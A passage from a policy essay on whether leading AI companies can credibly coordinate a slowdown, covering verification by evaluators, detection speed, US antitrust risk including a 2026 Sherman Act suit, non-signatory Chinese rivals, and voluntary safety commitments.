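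All of these methods would also expose sensitive information. Competitors could learn a company's priorities from figures on its computing power, and a close follower could learn that the leader was within reach. Evaluators might see research secrets and unreleased models, and each additional person with access could leak them. This is a commercial version of the transparency trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. An intermediary can reduce the exposure. In the rocket game, players saw each other's arsenals directly, whereas an evaluator could tell rivals whether a company was keeping its promises and nothing else. The rivals would have to trust the evaluator, which is harder to arrange between hostile governments than between companies in one country.

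### Whether retaliation would come in time

Speed of detection matters most when a race may end soon. Suppose each round of the running contest represents three months of the AI race. If the race is expected to last another two years, the continuation probability is 0.875, and a pact to spend 5 can survive even if a breach stays hidden for 18 months. If the race is expected to last another six months, the probability is 0.5, and the pact fails unless rivals discover a breach within about three months.

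Even this is too optimistic if an early lead is hard to reverse, as it was in the AI race experiment. Amodei worries most that AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI. If starting that process first gives a developer an advantage, one that cheats once could stay ahead. Checks before or during training would then help more than retaliation afterwards. A resident evaluator might notice a breach within days, whereas an annual audit would do little to protect such a pact.

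### Competition law

A pact to slow down may be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who want better products have reason to object if the makers agree to improve them more slowly. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown and written that some safety talks would need a legal waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company wouldn't wait for one, and an OpenAI official then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat these statements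 as an offer, an acceptance and a confirmation, but they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

Whether or not courts accept this theory, companies that send messages about slowing down now risk the cost of a lawsuit. This risk doesn't make the messages more believable. A costly message is informative if sending it costs an insincere company more than a sincere one, but a lawsuit can cost both the same.

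AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call it a ruse. Leading companies have a motive for such a ruse, since a pact that freezes everyone's position would benefit them.

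Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their safety work. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues that existing law leaves more room for it than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of competition-law experts about an exemption, and most of those it quotes opposed one but saw value in official guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One form of guidance is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. Another doubted that courts can weigh safety against competition at all, citing a Supreme Court case that engineers lost after arguing that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

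Competition law therefore places the fewest restrictions on the tools that worked least reliably in the laboratory. Rival companies can announce their own intentions and share safety research with relatively little legal risk, but a private agreement to limit the pace of development, with penalties for cheating, looks much more like a cartel. A law that imposes the same limit on every company largely avoids this problem, because the companies would be obeying a public rule rather than an agreement with each other.

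### Rivals who did not sign

Even a perfectly enforced American law would not bind Chinese developers. Critics of a slowdown fear these developers would profit from others' restraint, like the outsider in the four-player contest. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

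In AI, unlike in the contest, followers learn from leaders. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to train on and less advanced technology to steal. Players in the Montreal patent races also learned from each other's work, but only when both invested. None of the experiments tested whether a follower slows down when the leader does, and the size of this effect in AI is uncertain.

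The objection matters more the longer the slowdown lasts. The 60 to 90-day wait would cause an estimated delay of two to five months, less than the lead Amodei describes. A year's delay from a cap on computing power could eliminate the lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting chip exports. Lifland thinks the slowdown needs to last years, longer than any current lead, and so wants the United States to pause and try to negotiate an agreement with China. Hostile governments would then have to verify each other's compliance, and inspections can expose the most in that situation.

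### Norms or mere reassurance

Voluntary commitments can lead to binding ones. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. The Seoul commitments called for other companies to do the same, and California then required large developers to have frameworks. Each step gave critics and lawmakers a text to hold companies to. If most developers would choose to be careful as long as others did too, as in a stag hunt, public promises may also reassure them enough to change their behavior.

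Safety commitments may also make lawmakers less likely to pass a law, by persuading them that the industry is handling the problem. In Basu's account of the White House Accord, Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against relying on the companies to police themselves, and notes that Anthropic is calling for a slowdown while it leads the race and prepares to sell shares to the public.

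One way to judge between these views is to see whether later commitments are easier to check and harder to abandon than earlier ones. Resident evaluators and the California law are improvements by this standard, but the joint declarations show less progress. In Seoul, companies promised to set limits on risk and to stop if they could not stay within them. The Paris Call was signed two and a half years later, when models were far more capable. It adds a promise to be able to shut models down but does not set a level of risk at which a developer would have to do so.
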